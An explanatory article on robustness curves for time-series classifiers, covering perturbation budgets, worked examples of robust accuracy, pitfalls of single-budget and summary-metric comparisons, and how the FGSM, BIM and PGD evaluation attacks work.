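# Robustness curves for time-series classifiers: accuracy against perturbation budget under single-step and iterative attacks

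## What does it mean to attack a time-series classifier within a budget?

A robustness curve plots a classifier's accuracy against the perturbation budget ε, the maximum amount by which an adversary may alter each input. At ε = 0 the curve shows ordinary accuracy, and it can only fall as the budget grows. For a time-series classifier, the input is a sequence of measurements, such as a heart recording, the noise of an engine, or a household's electricity use over a day.

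### Series and classifiers

A time series is an ordered list of real numbers, X = (x₁, x₂, …, x_T), where T is its length. A univariate series has one number per time step, while a multivariate series has one for each of several channels, so a recording of length T with D channels is a table of T rows and D columns. The values don't have to be ordered by time. For example, researchers treat the spectrum of a coffee sample, which is ordered by wavelength, as a time series because the order of its values carries information.

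Ismail Fawaz (2020), in *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification*, illustrates time-series classification with electrocardiograms (ECGs). A model is trained on labelled recordings from healthy people and from patients with heart disease, then predicts whether a new recording shows a pathology. The model, called a classifier, takes in a series and returns one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction.

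Most of the neural networks that do this job belong to four families:

- Convolutional networks slide short learned filters along the series and summarise the responses.
- Recurrent networks read the series step by step and carry a hidden state forward.
- Transformers compare every time step with every other, at a cost that grows with the square of the length.
- State-space models also carry a hidden state h, but update it by a linear rule, h_k = A·h_{k−1} + B·x_k, which keeps the cost close to proportional to the length.

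Convolutional networks have long done best at classification, though state-space models are catching up. *MambaSL* (2026) describes a single-layer state-space model that beat the next-best method by 1.41 percentage points across a standard multivariate benchmark. *A Simple State Space Model Excels at Multivariate Time Series Classification* (Saadatmand, Webb and colleagues, 2026) reports that an older, simpler state-space design was more accurate and faster than the Mamba type. In all four families, small changes in the input produce smooth, computable changes in the scores, and this matters more to an attacker than which family the classifier belongs to. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training series, lacks this property, so an attacker who relies on gradients has to replace the classifier with a smoothed version first.

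### The loss and its gradient

The loss J measures how wrong the classifier is on one series. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1.

Training uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, to adjust them so that the loss falls on fixed data. An attack leaves the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss, so it needs the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient has T entries, one per time step (or T × D for a multivariate series). If the third entry is +2, raising x₃ by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.02; if it is −2, lowering x₃ by 0.01 has the same effect. Backpropagation, which computes the weight gradients in training, also computes the input gradient in a single pass.

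Computing the loss requires a label, and an attacker may not have the true one. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) attacked test series without using the test labels. An attacker without the labels can use the network's own prediction instead, which matches the true label on any series the network classifies correctly.

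### Which changes the budget allows

A perturbation δ is a series of the same shape as X, and the attacked input is X + δ. If X + δ changes the prediction while δ stays within the budget, X + δ is an adversarial example. To say what "within the budget" means one needs a measure of size, and the usual measure is the L-infinity norm:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δ_T|.

The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε lets the adversary change every value in the series, each by at most ε, up or down. Take the five-point series (0, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5) and a budget of 0.1:

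| Perturbation δ | Resulting series | Largest change | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.04, 0, 0, −0.07) | (0, 1.54, 0.5, −0.5, −1.57) | 0.07 | yes |
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 1.4, 0.6, −0.6, −1.4) | 0.1 | yes |
| (0, 0, 0.15, 0, 0) | (0, 1.5, 0.65, −0.5, −1.5) | 0.15 | no |
| (0, −1.5, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 1.5 | no |

The second perturbation is allowed even though it moves all five values, for a total movement of 0.5, while the third is not allowed because it moves one value by 0.15. The last row is the original series delayed by one step, with the first value repeated. A person looking at a plot would hardly notice the delay, but the change is fifteen times the budget. The allowed inputs fill a box around X, in this case a five-dimensional cube with sides of length 0.2.

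A perturbation with a small L-infinity norm can still change a classifier's output substantially. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a paper on image classifiers, explains this with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. Shifting every input by ε in the direction that harms the classification changes the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the weights average 0.02 in absolute value and ε is 0.1, the score changes by 0.01 on a series of 5 points and by 1 on a series of 500, although the L-infinity norm of the perturbation is 0.1 in both cases. This assumes that weights do not shrink as series get longer, which may not hold for a trained network, but it explains why changes too small to see can add up.

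Another weakness of the box as a description of realistic tampering is that it doesn't limit how jagged δ can be. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019) reports that a standard attack, applied directly to single-lead heart recordings, left square-wave artefacts that no heart would produce, so the researchers built a smoothed attack instead. A perturbation can therefore stay within the budget and still look wrong to a cardiologist, while a harmless delay exceeds it. Researchers keep using the L-infinity norm mostly because it is simple and lets them compare results. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026), for example, still uses it.

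### What the adversary knows and wants

The taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, sorts attacks by what the attacker knows (NIST, 2025). A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the weights, and can therefore compute the input gradient exactly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most send it inputs and see its outputs. Gray-box attackers range between these two, and one might know the architecture but not the weights.

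Limiting an attacker to black-box access protects a model less than one might expect. The attacker can estimate gradients from many queries, or train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and try the resulting perturbed series on the original model. Such attacks often transfer. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that series perturbed to fool one convolutional network also fooled a second one with a different design.

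Few real attackers have white-box access, and NIST calls the assumptions behind it very strong. White-box tests are still useful because they approximate the worst case. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge of it should also withstand one who knows less. This inference holds only if the white-box attack uses that knowledge well, because a weak attack can make a fragile model look robust even with full access.

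Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the prediction becomes any wrong class, and a targeted attack succeeds only if it becomes a particular wrong class chosen in advance. The two goals are the same when there are only two classes. With more classes, every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the best untargeted attack lowers accuracy at least as much as the best targeted attack with the same budget. Attacks below are white-box and untargeted unless stated otherwise.

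A one-step attack computes the input gradient once and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. An iterative attack takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and resets any value that has moved more than ε from its original to that limit. *GENADA* (2026), which proposes a newer kind of attack, still names the one-step method and two iterative ones as the standard baselines.

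### The UCR archive and z-normalisation

Much of the evidence on univariate series comes from the public UCR archive, named after the University of California, Riverside. The archive opened in 2002 with 16 datasets, grew to 85 in 2015 and reached 128 in 2018 (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018, *The UCR Time Series Archive*). Its data include heart recordings, engine sensor readings, insect wingbeats and outlines traced from images. Each dataset has a fixed split into training and test series, so different groups can check that they get the same result from the same method. The multivariate counterpart, the UEA archive, held 30 datasets from 2018 until Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) expanded it to 133 in *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*.

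Some of these datasets are tiny. Beef, a set of meat spectra, has 30 test series, so each misclassified series lowers accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. A robustness curve for Beef can therefore change only in steps of at least that size, and small differences between two such curves mean little.

Most of the archive's older series are z-normalised. Z-normalising a series means subtracting its mean from every value and dividing by its standard deviation, so that the result has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The five-point series above could have started as temperatures of 20, 23, 21, 19 and 17 degrees, which have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2 and normalise to (0, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5). Dau and colleagues defend the practice with GunPoint, a dataset that tracks the hand of an actor who either draws a gun or just points. A classifier could gain a little from the absolute height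 of the hand, but it would lose that advantage if the camera zoomed or the actor wore higher heels. Normalisation removes such differences in offset and scale.

The collection mixes normalised and raw data because the archivists supplied raw data where they could for the 2018 additions. *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024) describes the first 85 datasets as already z-normalised and some of the 43 later ones as not normalised. *Time Series Classification through Diffeomorphic Time Warping (DiffTW)* (2026) used its own selection of 85 from the full 128 and had to normalise nine of them by hand.

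Even the older part has errors. *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026) reports that in ECG200, a set of heartbeats, the sum of the squared values is enough to classify every series correctly. This could not happen under correct z-normalisation, which gives all series of the same length the same sum of squares. Such errors affect the budget because ε is in the units of the data the attack receives. An ε of 0.1 is 0.2 degrees on the normalised temperatures but 0.1 degrees on the raw ones.

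### Why anyone measures this

One reason to study these attacks is deliberate tampering. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues use the Coffee dataset, where the classifier tells Arabica beans from the cheaper Robusta by their spectra. A seller who could slightly alter the recorded spectrum might pass off Robusta as Arabica. The same paper raises similar worries about engine sensors and emissions tests, and about medical records where an algorithm decides on reimbursement. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) cites an estimate that medical fraud was as high as $272 billion in 2011. It also notes that insurers often demand a specific test result before they pay a claim, so whoever submits the result has a reason to alter it.

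A small perturbation budget suits electricity theft less well. Li, Yang and Sun (2020), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-based Energy Theft Detection in AMI*, studied a customer who has broken into their own smart meter and can report any readings they like to a utility that screens for theft with a neural network. They treated black-box access as the realistic case and white-box access as the insider or worst case. Normal customers in their data used about 32 kWh a day, but the thief wants to report as close to zero as the detector will accept, however far that is from the true readings. The attack is therefore more naturally formulated as minimising total reported consumption, subject to a verdict of "normal", than as staying within a small ε of an honest reading.

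A more general doubt about the tampering story is that people with a motive to cheat will often use crude methods if they work, and a curve computed from gradients is little guide to how a classifier handles those methods. NIST recounts a study of a commercial image-based detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images without optimising anything.

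The other motive is noise, which occurs without an adversary. Sensors have limited precision, electrodes shift on the skin, and electronics add fluctuations. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier has no good reason to respond to a change smaller than the sensor can resolve. Noise above that threshold does measurable harm. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* tested networks that were trained on clean recordings, with each recording converted into an image. Slow drift of the baseline lowered the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, by less than 0.04. Electrode movement and motion artefacts lowered it by about 0.1 with one type of image and about 0.2 with the other.

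That experiment measures the effect of typical noise, whereas an attack searches for the worst noise of a given size, and the effects can differ greatly. Random errors raise a score at some time steps and lower it at others, so they largely cancel. An attack chooses errors that all push the score in the same direction. Real noise will almost never do this, so accuracy under attack understates how well the model will do in ordinary use. Which measure is more useful depends on how serious a mistake would be and whether the operator needs an assurance that covers every noise pattern of a given size or only the usual ones.

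Operators at CERN want the stronger assurance for a convolutional network that helps them align a crystal, which steers stray particles out of the Large Hadron Collider's beam. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) examined this network in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*. The network takes a two-channel series from radiation monitors while the crystal rotates, and predicts whether the crystal has reached the right angle. A false alarm can end the scan at a poor angle, and a miss means scanning again. Nobody is attacking this system, so Fink and colleagues set the budget from the noise in normal monitor signals, as a cautious upper bound. They allowed 0.10 of each channel's standard deviation for fluctuations that both monitors share, since both respond to the same beam, and 0.02 for noise particular to each channel.

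## What is a robustness curve, and what does a single budget hide?

The team at CERN could fix its budgets in advance because it knew how noisy its monitors were. Most people who test a classifier don't know the noise level, so they need to know the classifier's accuracy at every budget. They can draw this curve of accuracy against budget from one number per test series.

### The definition

The minimum flipping distance of a series, d, is the smallest ε at which some perturbation within the budget makes the classifier wrong. If the classifier is wrong to begin with, d is 0. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test series whose flipping distance exceeds ε:

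A(ε) = (number of test series with d > ε) / (number of test series)

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the curve as the fraction of test series whose flipping distance exceeds each budget. If ten series have flipping distances of 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.40, then nine exceed 0, five exceed 0.1 and two exceed 0.2, so the curve is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 at those budgets and reaches zero at 0.40.

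At ε = 0 the formula counts the series with d > 0, which are the ones the classifier gets right, so the true curve starts at clean accuracy. It never rises as ε grows, because every series counted at ε = 0.2 is also counted at ε = 0.1. With a finite test set, the curve is a step function that drops at each flipping distance.

Many papers plot error instead of accuracy. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) uses the robust risk, which is 1 − A(ε) and equals the ordinary error rate at ε = 0. For such papers, the accuracies below are 1 minus the published error.

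For a neural network, d usually takes too much computation to find exactly. A perturbation that causes a misclassification shows only that d is no larger than that perturbation's size, even if it comes from a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works. A measured curve therefore lies on or above the true one.

### Wrong predictions and changed predictions

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) defines a second curve, the margin curve. It plots the share of inputs for which a perturbation of size ε or less can change the prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right. It starts at 0 for every classifier and rises with ε.

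The two curves treat initial mistakes differently. A heart recording that the network misclassifies before any perturbation counts as an error on the robustness curve at every budget, but it counts toward the margin curve only once ε is large enough to change the prediction, possibly to the correct one. The margin curve is close to one minus robust accuracy when a classifier makes few initial mistakes. A classifier that labels every recording healthy has a margin curve of 0 at every budget, while its robust accuracy stays at the share of healthy recordings in the test set.

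A margin curve doesn't require labels, so an operator could draw one from stored, unlabelled sensor traces. It measures how stable the predictions are, but stable predictions can still be wrong.

Papers on attacks often report a success rate. For untargeted attacks, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) defines this as the share of initially correct inputs that the attack turns into errors. For the true curve, it equals 1 − A(ε)/A(0). If accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the success rate is 25%, although accuracy has dropped by 20 percentage points.

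### A curve that can be calculated exactly

In some simple cases, a short calculation gives the whole curve. One example has two equally common classes of series. Each value is +μ in one class and −μ in the other, plus Gaussian noise that has standard deviation 1 and is independent from step to step. The classifier sums the T values and predicts the positive class if the sum S is above zero.

For a series from the positive class, S has mean Tμ and standard deviation √T. The adversary wants to push S below zero, and the best way to do this is to lower every value by the full ε, which lowers S by Tε. The classifier stays correct as long as S > Tε, so the flipping distance is S/T, the average value of the series. This average has mean μ and standard deviation 1/√T. The probability that it exceeds ε is

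A(ε) = Φ(√T(μ − ε)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The negative class gives the same result by symmetry. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, derive a formula for any linear classifier on two Gaussian classes, and it reduces to this one when all the weights are 1.

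With μ = 0.2, the formula gives the middle column below for series of 100 steps. The other columns are for shorter and longer series. They can also describe classifiers that read only the first T steps of one long recording, because the adversary gains nothing by changing steps the classifier ignores.

| Budget ε | T = 25 | T = 100 | T = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.691 | 0.841 | 0.977 |
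| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.3 | 0.309 | 0.159 | 0.023 |
| 0.4 | 0.159 | 0.023 | 0.000 |

All three curves pass through 0.5 at ε = μ. At that budget the adversary can shift both classes to a mean of zero, which makes them indistinguishable, so no classifier can do better than guessing. A classifier that reads more time steps has a steeper curve on both sides of this point.

The drop from 0.977 to 0.841 at ε = 0.1 comes from the data, not from a flaw in the classifier. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues give the conditions under which the most accurate classifier is also the most robust one. This example meets those conditions at every budget up to μ, so no classifier that reads the same 100 steps could score above 0.841 at ε = 0.1.

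The calculation assumes that the classifier is given equal weights for every step, but a trained model has to estimate its weights, which makes robustness harder to achieve. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a two-Gaussian model in which a single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. To keep that accuracy under attack at a fixed budget, the number of training examples has to grow roughly as the square root of the input's length.

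### Why random noise of the same size does so little

Adding random noise, drawn independently and uniformly between −0.2 and 0.2, to each of the 100 values lowers accuracy only from 0.9772 to 0.9765, whereas an adversary with a budget of 0.2 lowers it to 0.5.

The adversary moves the sum S by 100 × 0.2 = 20, which is the distance from the class mean to the decision boundary. Each random change has a standard deviation of 0.2/√3, or about 0.115. Because the changes are independent, they partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of only √100 × 0.115, or about 1.15. This raises the standard deviation of S from 10, due to the noise already in the data, to 10.07. Random noise would need an amplitude of 3 to lower accuracy to 0.841, which the adversary does with a budget of 0.1.

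This gap depends on how evenly the classifier spreads its weights across time steps. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) divide the amplitude at which uniform noise flips a linear classifier's prediction with some small fixed probability by the size of the smallest perturbation that flips it. Up to constants, this ratio is the sum of the weights' absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. For a series of T steps with equal weights, the ratio is √T, or 10 for 100 steps. If the classifier uses only one step, the ratio is 1, and random noise flips the prediction at about the same amplitude as an adversarial perturbation. The result extends to non-linear classifiers whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the data, and it predicted the behaviour of image networks well.

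Earlier work found the same pattern with perturbations measured by Euclidean length. In an example from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs tolerated at least 15 times more random noise than adversarial noise. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers an adversary who can choose the worst perturbation only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. This adversary needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as large as an unrestricted one does. When m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10, so even limited freedom to choose the perturbation makes it much more damaging than random noise. A test that adds random noise of size ε therefore gives almost no information about robust accuracy at ε.

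### Why one budget misleads

In the worked example, the classifiers' accuracy ranking reverses at ε = 0.2. At 0.1, the classifier that uses 400 steps has an accuracy of 0.977, against 0.691 for the one that uses 25, so someone who tested only at that budget would choose the 400-step classifier. At 0.3, its accuracy is 0.023, against 0.309 for the 25-step classifier. Both are then less accurate than a classifier that always gives the same answer, which, as Schmidt and colleagues note, keeps a robust accuracy of 1/2 at every budget when the classes are balanced.

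Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, illustrate the problem with two decision boundaries, one smooth and one squiggly, that perfectly separate the classes in the same set of points. At a certain budget ε, the squiggly boundary has a robust accuracy of 1 and the smooth one has 0.5. At 2ε, the squiggly boundary drops to 0 while the smooth one stays at 0.5. An author could make either classifier look far better than the other by choosing the budget.

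They also prove that two curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite sets of budgets that don't overlap, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second. The proof places all the data on a line, with one class far to the left and the other far to the right. One classifier has its threshold near the left group and the other has its threshold near the right group. Both are perfectly accurate on unperturbed data, and over the budgets in question each curve depends only on the distances between its threshold and the points in the nearby group. The proof chooses those distances so that the two curves drop alternately.

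This proves only that crossings are possible, so Risse and colleagues also looked for them in trained models. They used small convolutional networks that other researchers had trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and budgets are usually multiples of 1/255, one step of an 8-bit colour channel. Besides standard training, the methods were adversarial training, which trains on attacked inputs; a robust loss, which bounds the loss under attack; and two forms of margin regularisation, which pushes decision boundaries away from the training data. With iterative attacks, Risse and colleagues measured these robust accuracies:

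| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Robust loss | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255, excluding standard training. Its last place depends on a difference of one percentage point, but its fall from 5 points ahead of the robust loss to 19 points behind is far too large to be explained by the choice of test images. All three budgets are within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 commonly use. These are image models, so the table doesn't show how often the curves of time-series classifiers cross.

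Dong and colleagues found another crossing on CIFAR-10, between two well-known forms of adversarial training. At ε = 0.05, TRADES was more accurate than training on projected gradient descent attacks, but at ε = 0.15 it was less accurate. Both models had been trained for a budget of 8/255 (about 0.03), where TRADES led by 56.8% to 48.3% under an iterative attack. Testing only at that budget would not have shown the reversal.

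Dobriban and colleagues show that for two Gaussian classes of unequal size, no classifier has both the lowest ordinary error and the lowest robust error. The curves of the classifier that is best without an adversary and the one that is best at a given positive budget must therefore cross somewhere between zero and that budget.

A fixed test budget can also become a training target. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for networks trained at ε = 0.1 on two sets of greyscale images, and the slope changed at about 0.1 for both sets. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundaries to just beyond the tested distance, which would give a good score at 0.1 but little protection at 0.12. The change in slope doesn't prove this, and a single measurement at 0.1 would not have shown that change.

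Even so, papers have commonly reported only one budget. Risse and colleagues counted 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single budget, five for a handful, and only five examined robustness across budgets in depth. Scionis and colleagues found in 2026 that benchmarks still rank image models at one budget, and that changing the budget changes the rank of nearly all the models.

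### Replacing the curve with one number

Curves are hard to rank, so researchers often summarise each one as a single number. One such number is the half-accuracy budget, the ε at which robust accuracy has fallen to half of clean accuracy. It equals the median flipping distance of the series that the classifier gets right without any perturbation. Another is the area under the curve, which equals the average flipping distance over all series, counting those misclassified without any perturbation as 0. The two are equal because a series with flipping distance d = 0.15 adds its share to the curve's height only from ε = 0 to ε = 0.15.

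For the ten series at the start of this section, the half-accuracy budget is 0.11 and the area is 0.123. The series with a flipping distance of 0.40 contributes almost a third of that area. If its flipping distance were 4.0 instead, the area would rise to 0.483, but the half-accuracy budget would stay at 0.11.

Neither number contains the clean accuracy, and in the Gaussian example both give a strange ranking:

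| Steps the classifier reads | Clean accuracy | Half-accuracy budget | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.841 | 0.240 | 0.217 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 0.203 | 0.201 |
| 400 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The 25-step classifier ranks first on both measures, although it is the least accurate at every budget below 0.2. Its half-accuracy budget is large partly because its clean accuracy is low, which makes half of that accuracy easy to stay above. Its area is large because averages over 25 steps vary a lot, and the few series with very high averages outweigh the many whose predictions flip at small budgets. Scionis and colleagues, who use the area themselves, warn that it does not show whether a model is strong at small or large budgets.

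Seemingly minor choices of definition can also reverse a ranking. Dong and colleagues report the median flipping distance over all images, including those the model misclassifies before any attack. Under an iterative attack, a model that averages its predictions over random internal noise had a higher median (0.018) than a model trained for provable robustness (0.016). At a budget of 8/255, however, the provable model was more accurate, at 34.3% against 23.5%. The half-accuracy budget also favours the provable model, which at 8/255 kept more than half of its 66.3% clean accuracy, while the noisy model had fallen well below half of its 86.1%.

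The area is also infinite for a classifier that always gives the same answer. No perturbation can flip the series it gets right, so their flipping distances are infinite. The usual remedy is to stop at a maximum budget. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for models that control simulated robots, joins the measured points with straight lines over a fixed grid of budgets and adjusts the area for the width of the grid. The choice of maximum can then change which classifier ranks higher. Up to ε = 0.2, the 100-step classifier has an area of 0.161 and the constant classifier has 0.100. Up to 0.4, both have exactly 0.200, and over any wider range the constant classifier has the larger area.

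Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, found that a similar average had misled research on randomised smoothing. This method classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes a vote, and uses the vote to compute a radius within which no perturbation changes the result. Researchers ranked training methods by the average of this radius. Sun and colleagues prove that a constant classifier can reach an arbitrarily large average if the number of noisy copies is large enough. They also show that the newer training methods had raised the average on CIFAR-10 while lowering accuracy on hard images. They set a record for the average themselves by discarding hard images during training and concentrating on easy ones. Part of this distortion is specific to smoothing, where the radius grows very steeply as the vote nears unanimity. But any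 average of distances can improve when a model gets better on easy inputs and worse on hard ones.

### What changes with another norm

In the worked example, the size of a perturbation is its largest entry. Common alternatives are the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L1 norm, the sum of their absolute values. Göpfert and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier, switching between these norms only stretches or compresses the robustness curve along the ε axis. The distance from an input x to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| divided by a number that depends on the weights w and the norm but not on x, so changing the norm multiplies every flipping distance by the same factor.

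Risse and colleagues extend the theorem to all norms of this family and give the factor. For the classifier that sums 100 values, the divisor is 100 in the L-infinity norm, 10 in L2 and 1 in L1. The curve has the same shape in all three norms, but robust accuracy reaches 0.5 at a budget of 0.2 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 20 in L1.

The factor differs between classifiers, so curves that cross in one norm may not cross in another. For example, a one-step classifier that reads only the first value of the series has a clean accuracy of 0.579. In the L-infinity norm, its curve crosses that of the 100-step classifier at a budget of 0.2, and at 0.4 its accuracy is 0.421, compared with 0.023 for the 100-step classifier. In the L2 norm, the 100-step curve stretches tenfold along the budget axis and the one-step curve does not change. The accuracies are then Φ(2 − ε) for the 100-step classifier and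 Φ(0.2 − ε) for the one-step classifier, so the 100-step classifier is more accurate at every budget.

For non-linear classifiers, which include all the neural networks discussed here, even the shape of the curve can change with the norm. Göpfert and colleagues give an example with a parabola as the decision boundary and a set of points that all lie at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from it. The L2 curve stays at its starting value until ε = 1 and then drops to zero at once. The points' L1 and L-infinity distances from the parabola vary, so the curves in those norms descend in several steps.

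## How do the one-step and iterative attacks work, and why do their curves separate?

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation can be calculated directly from the weights. Neural networks have no such formula, so an attacker has to search the box of allowed inputs for a series that changes the prediction. At larger budgets, iterative attacks are usually better at finding one than the one-step attack, but they require more computation.

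### The one-step attack

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014. It replaces the loss by its linear approximation at the original series X. If the input gradient there is g, with entries g₁, …, g_T, then for a small perturbation δ

J(X + δ) ≈ J(X) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_Tδ_T.

The L-infinity budget limits each δ_t separately, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own. The term g_tδ_t is largest when δ_t has the sign of g_t and the full size ε, which makes it ε|g_t|. The best perturbation for the approximated loss is therefore

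δ = ε · sign(g),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |g_T|), the budget times the L1 norm of the gradient.

Suppose the loss gradient for a five-point series is (2, −1, 0.5, 0, −0.5) and the budget is 0.1. FGSM then adds (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0, −0.1), and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The loss is four times less sensitive to the third value than to the first, but FGSM moves both equally because the budget limits each value separately, so moving one less would not let another move more. The fourth value does not change because the sign of zero is zero.

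The formula uses the sign of the gradient because the budget is set in the L-infinity norm. Under an L2 budget, the attacker has to share a fixed total among the time steps, and the best linear choice is a perturbation proportional to the gradient itself. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* (2025) compares the two steps on time-series classifiers and concludes that the plain gradient step beats the sign step at equal L2 size. In the five-point example, the sign step has an L2 length of 0.2. A plain gradient step of that length raises the approximated loss by 0.47 instead of 0.4, but it moves the first value by 0.17, which exceeds the L-infinity budget of 0.1.

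### When one step is enough

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere in the box. The guarantee also holds if the gradient varies but none of its entries changes sign inside the box, because the loss then rises steadily towards a single corner.

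A linear classifier with two classes meets this condition. Its loss depends on the series only through the score w·x + b, and always falls as the score moves towards the correct class. The gradient is therefore w times a number that varies in size but never in sign. Because the loss is curved, the predicted rise in loss is only approximate, even though the perturbation is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the one-step attack on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

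An iterative attack on such a model takes every step in the same direction and ends at the same corner as FGSM, provided its steps add up to enough distance to reach it. Both attacks then produce the true robustness curve. In the Gaussian example, FGSM is the adversary that lowers every value by ε.

With three or more classes, even a linear model can violate the condition. Its gradient is a sum of the weight differences between the correct class and each wrong class, each scaled by that wrong class's current probability. Those probabilities change as the attack alters the series, which may flip some of the gradient's signs.

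### Taking several steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned FGSM into the basic iterative method (BIM), which some papers call iFGSM. For a series X with label y, a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps I, it works like this:

1. Set X′ = X.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss J(X′, y) with respect to X′.
3. Add α to every value of X′ whose gradient entry is positive, and subtract α where it is negative.
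4. Clip X′ to the box: reset any value above x_t + ε to x_t + ε, and any value below x_t − ε to x_t − ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until I steps are done.

For images, Kurakin and colleagues also kept pixel values between 0 and 255. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues set no such limit in their version for time series, and a z-normalised series has no fixed range to enforce.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack. Projection means moving a point that has left the allowed region to the nearest point inside it, which for this box is the same as clipping. With restarts, the attack runs as follows:

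1. Draw a random number between −ε and ε for each time step and add these numbers to X to get X′.
2. Run steps 2 to 5 of BIM from this X′.
3. If the classifier gets X′ wrong, stop and count the series as flipped.
4. Otherwise, go back to step 1 with new random numbers, until R starts are used up.
5. Count the series as correct at this budget only if all R starts failed.

Papers use these names loosely. For example, *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training* (Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, 2020) calls its attack PGD, but the attack starts at the clean input, so it is BIM in the terms used here.

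### Choosing the settings

Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves every value with a non-zero gradient by α, however steep the loss is. BIM can therefore use its whole budget only if I × α is at least ε. *GENADA* accordingly gives ε/I and ε as the limits for α, but both extremes are poor choices. At α = ε/I, a value reaches the edge of the box only if its gradient never changes sign, because there is no spare step to correct a mistake. At α = ε, the first step is FGSM, and later steps can only set each value's perturbation to −ε, 0 or ε.

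After a random start, an attack may have to move a value farther, from −ε to +ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 50 steps of ε/4, which cover more than six times that distance. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3. Those steps cover at most 0.4, so a value that starts near −0.3 cannot reach +0.3. This may partly explain why 100 steps did better.

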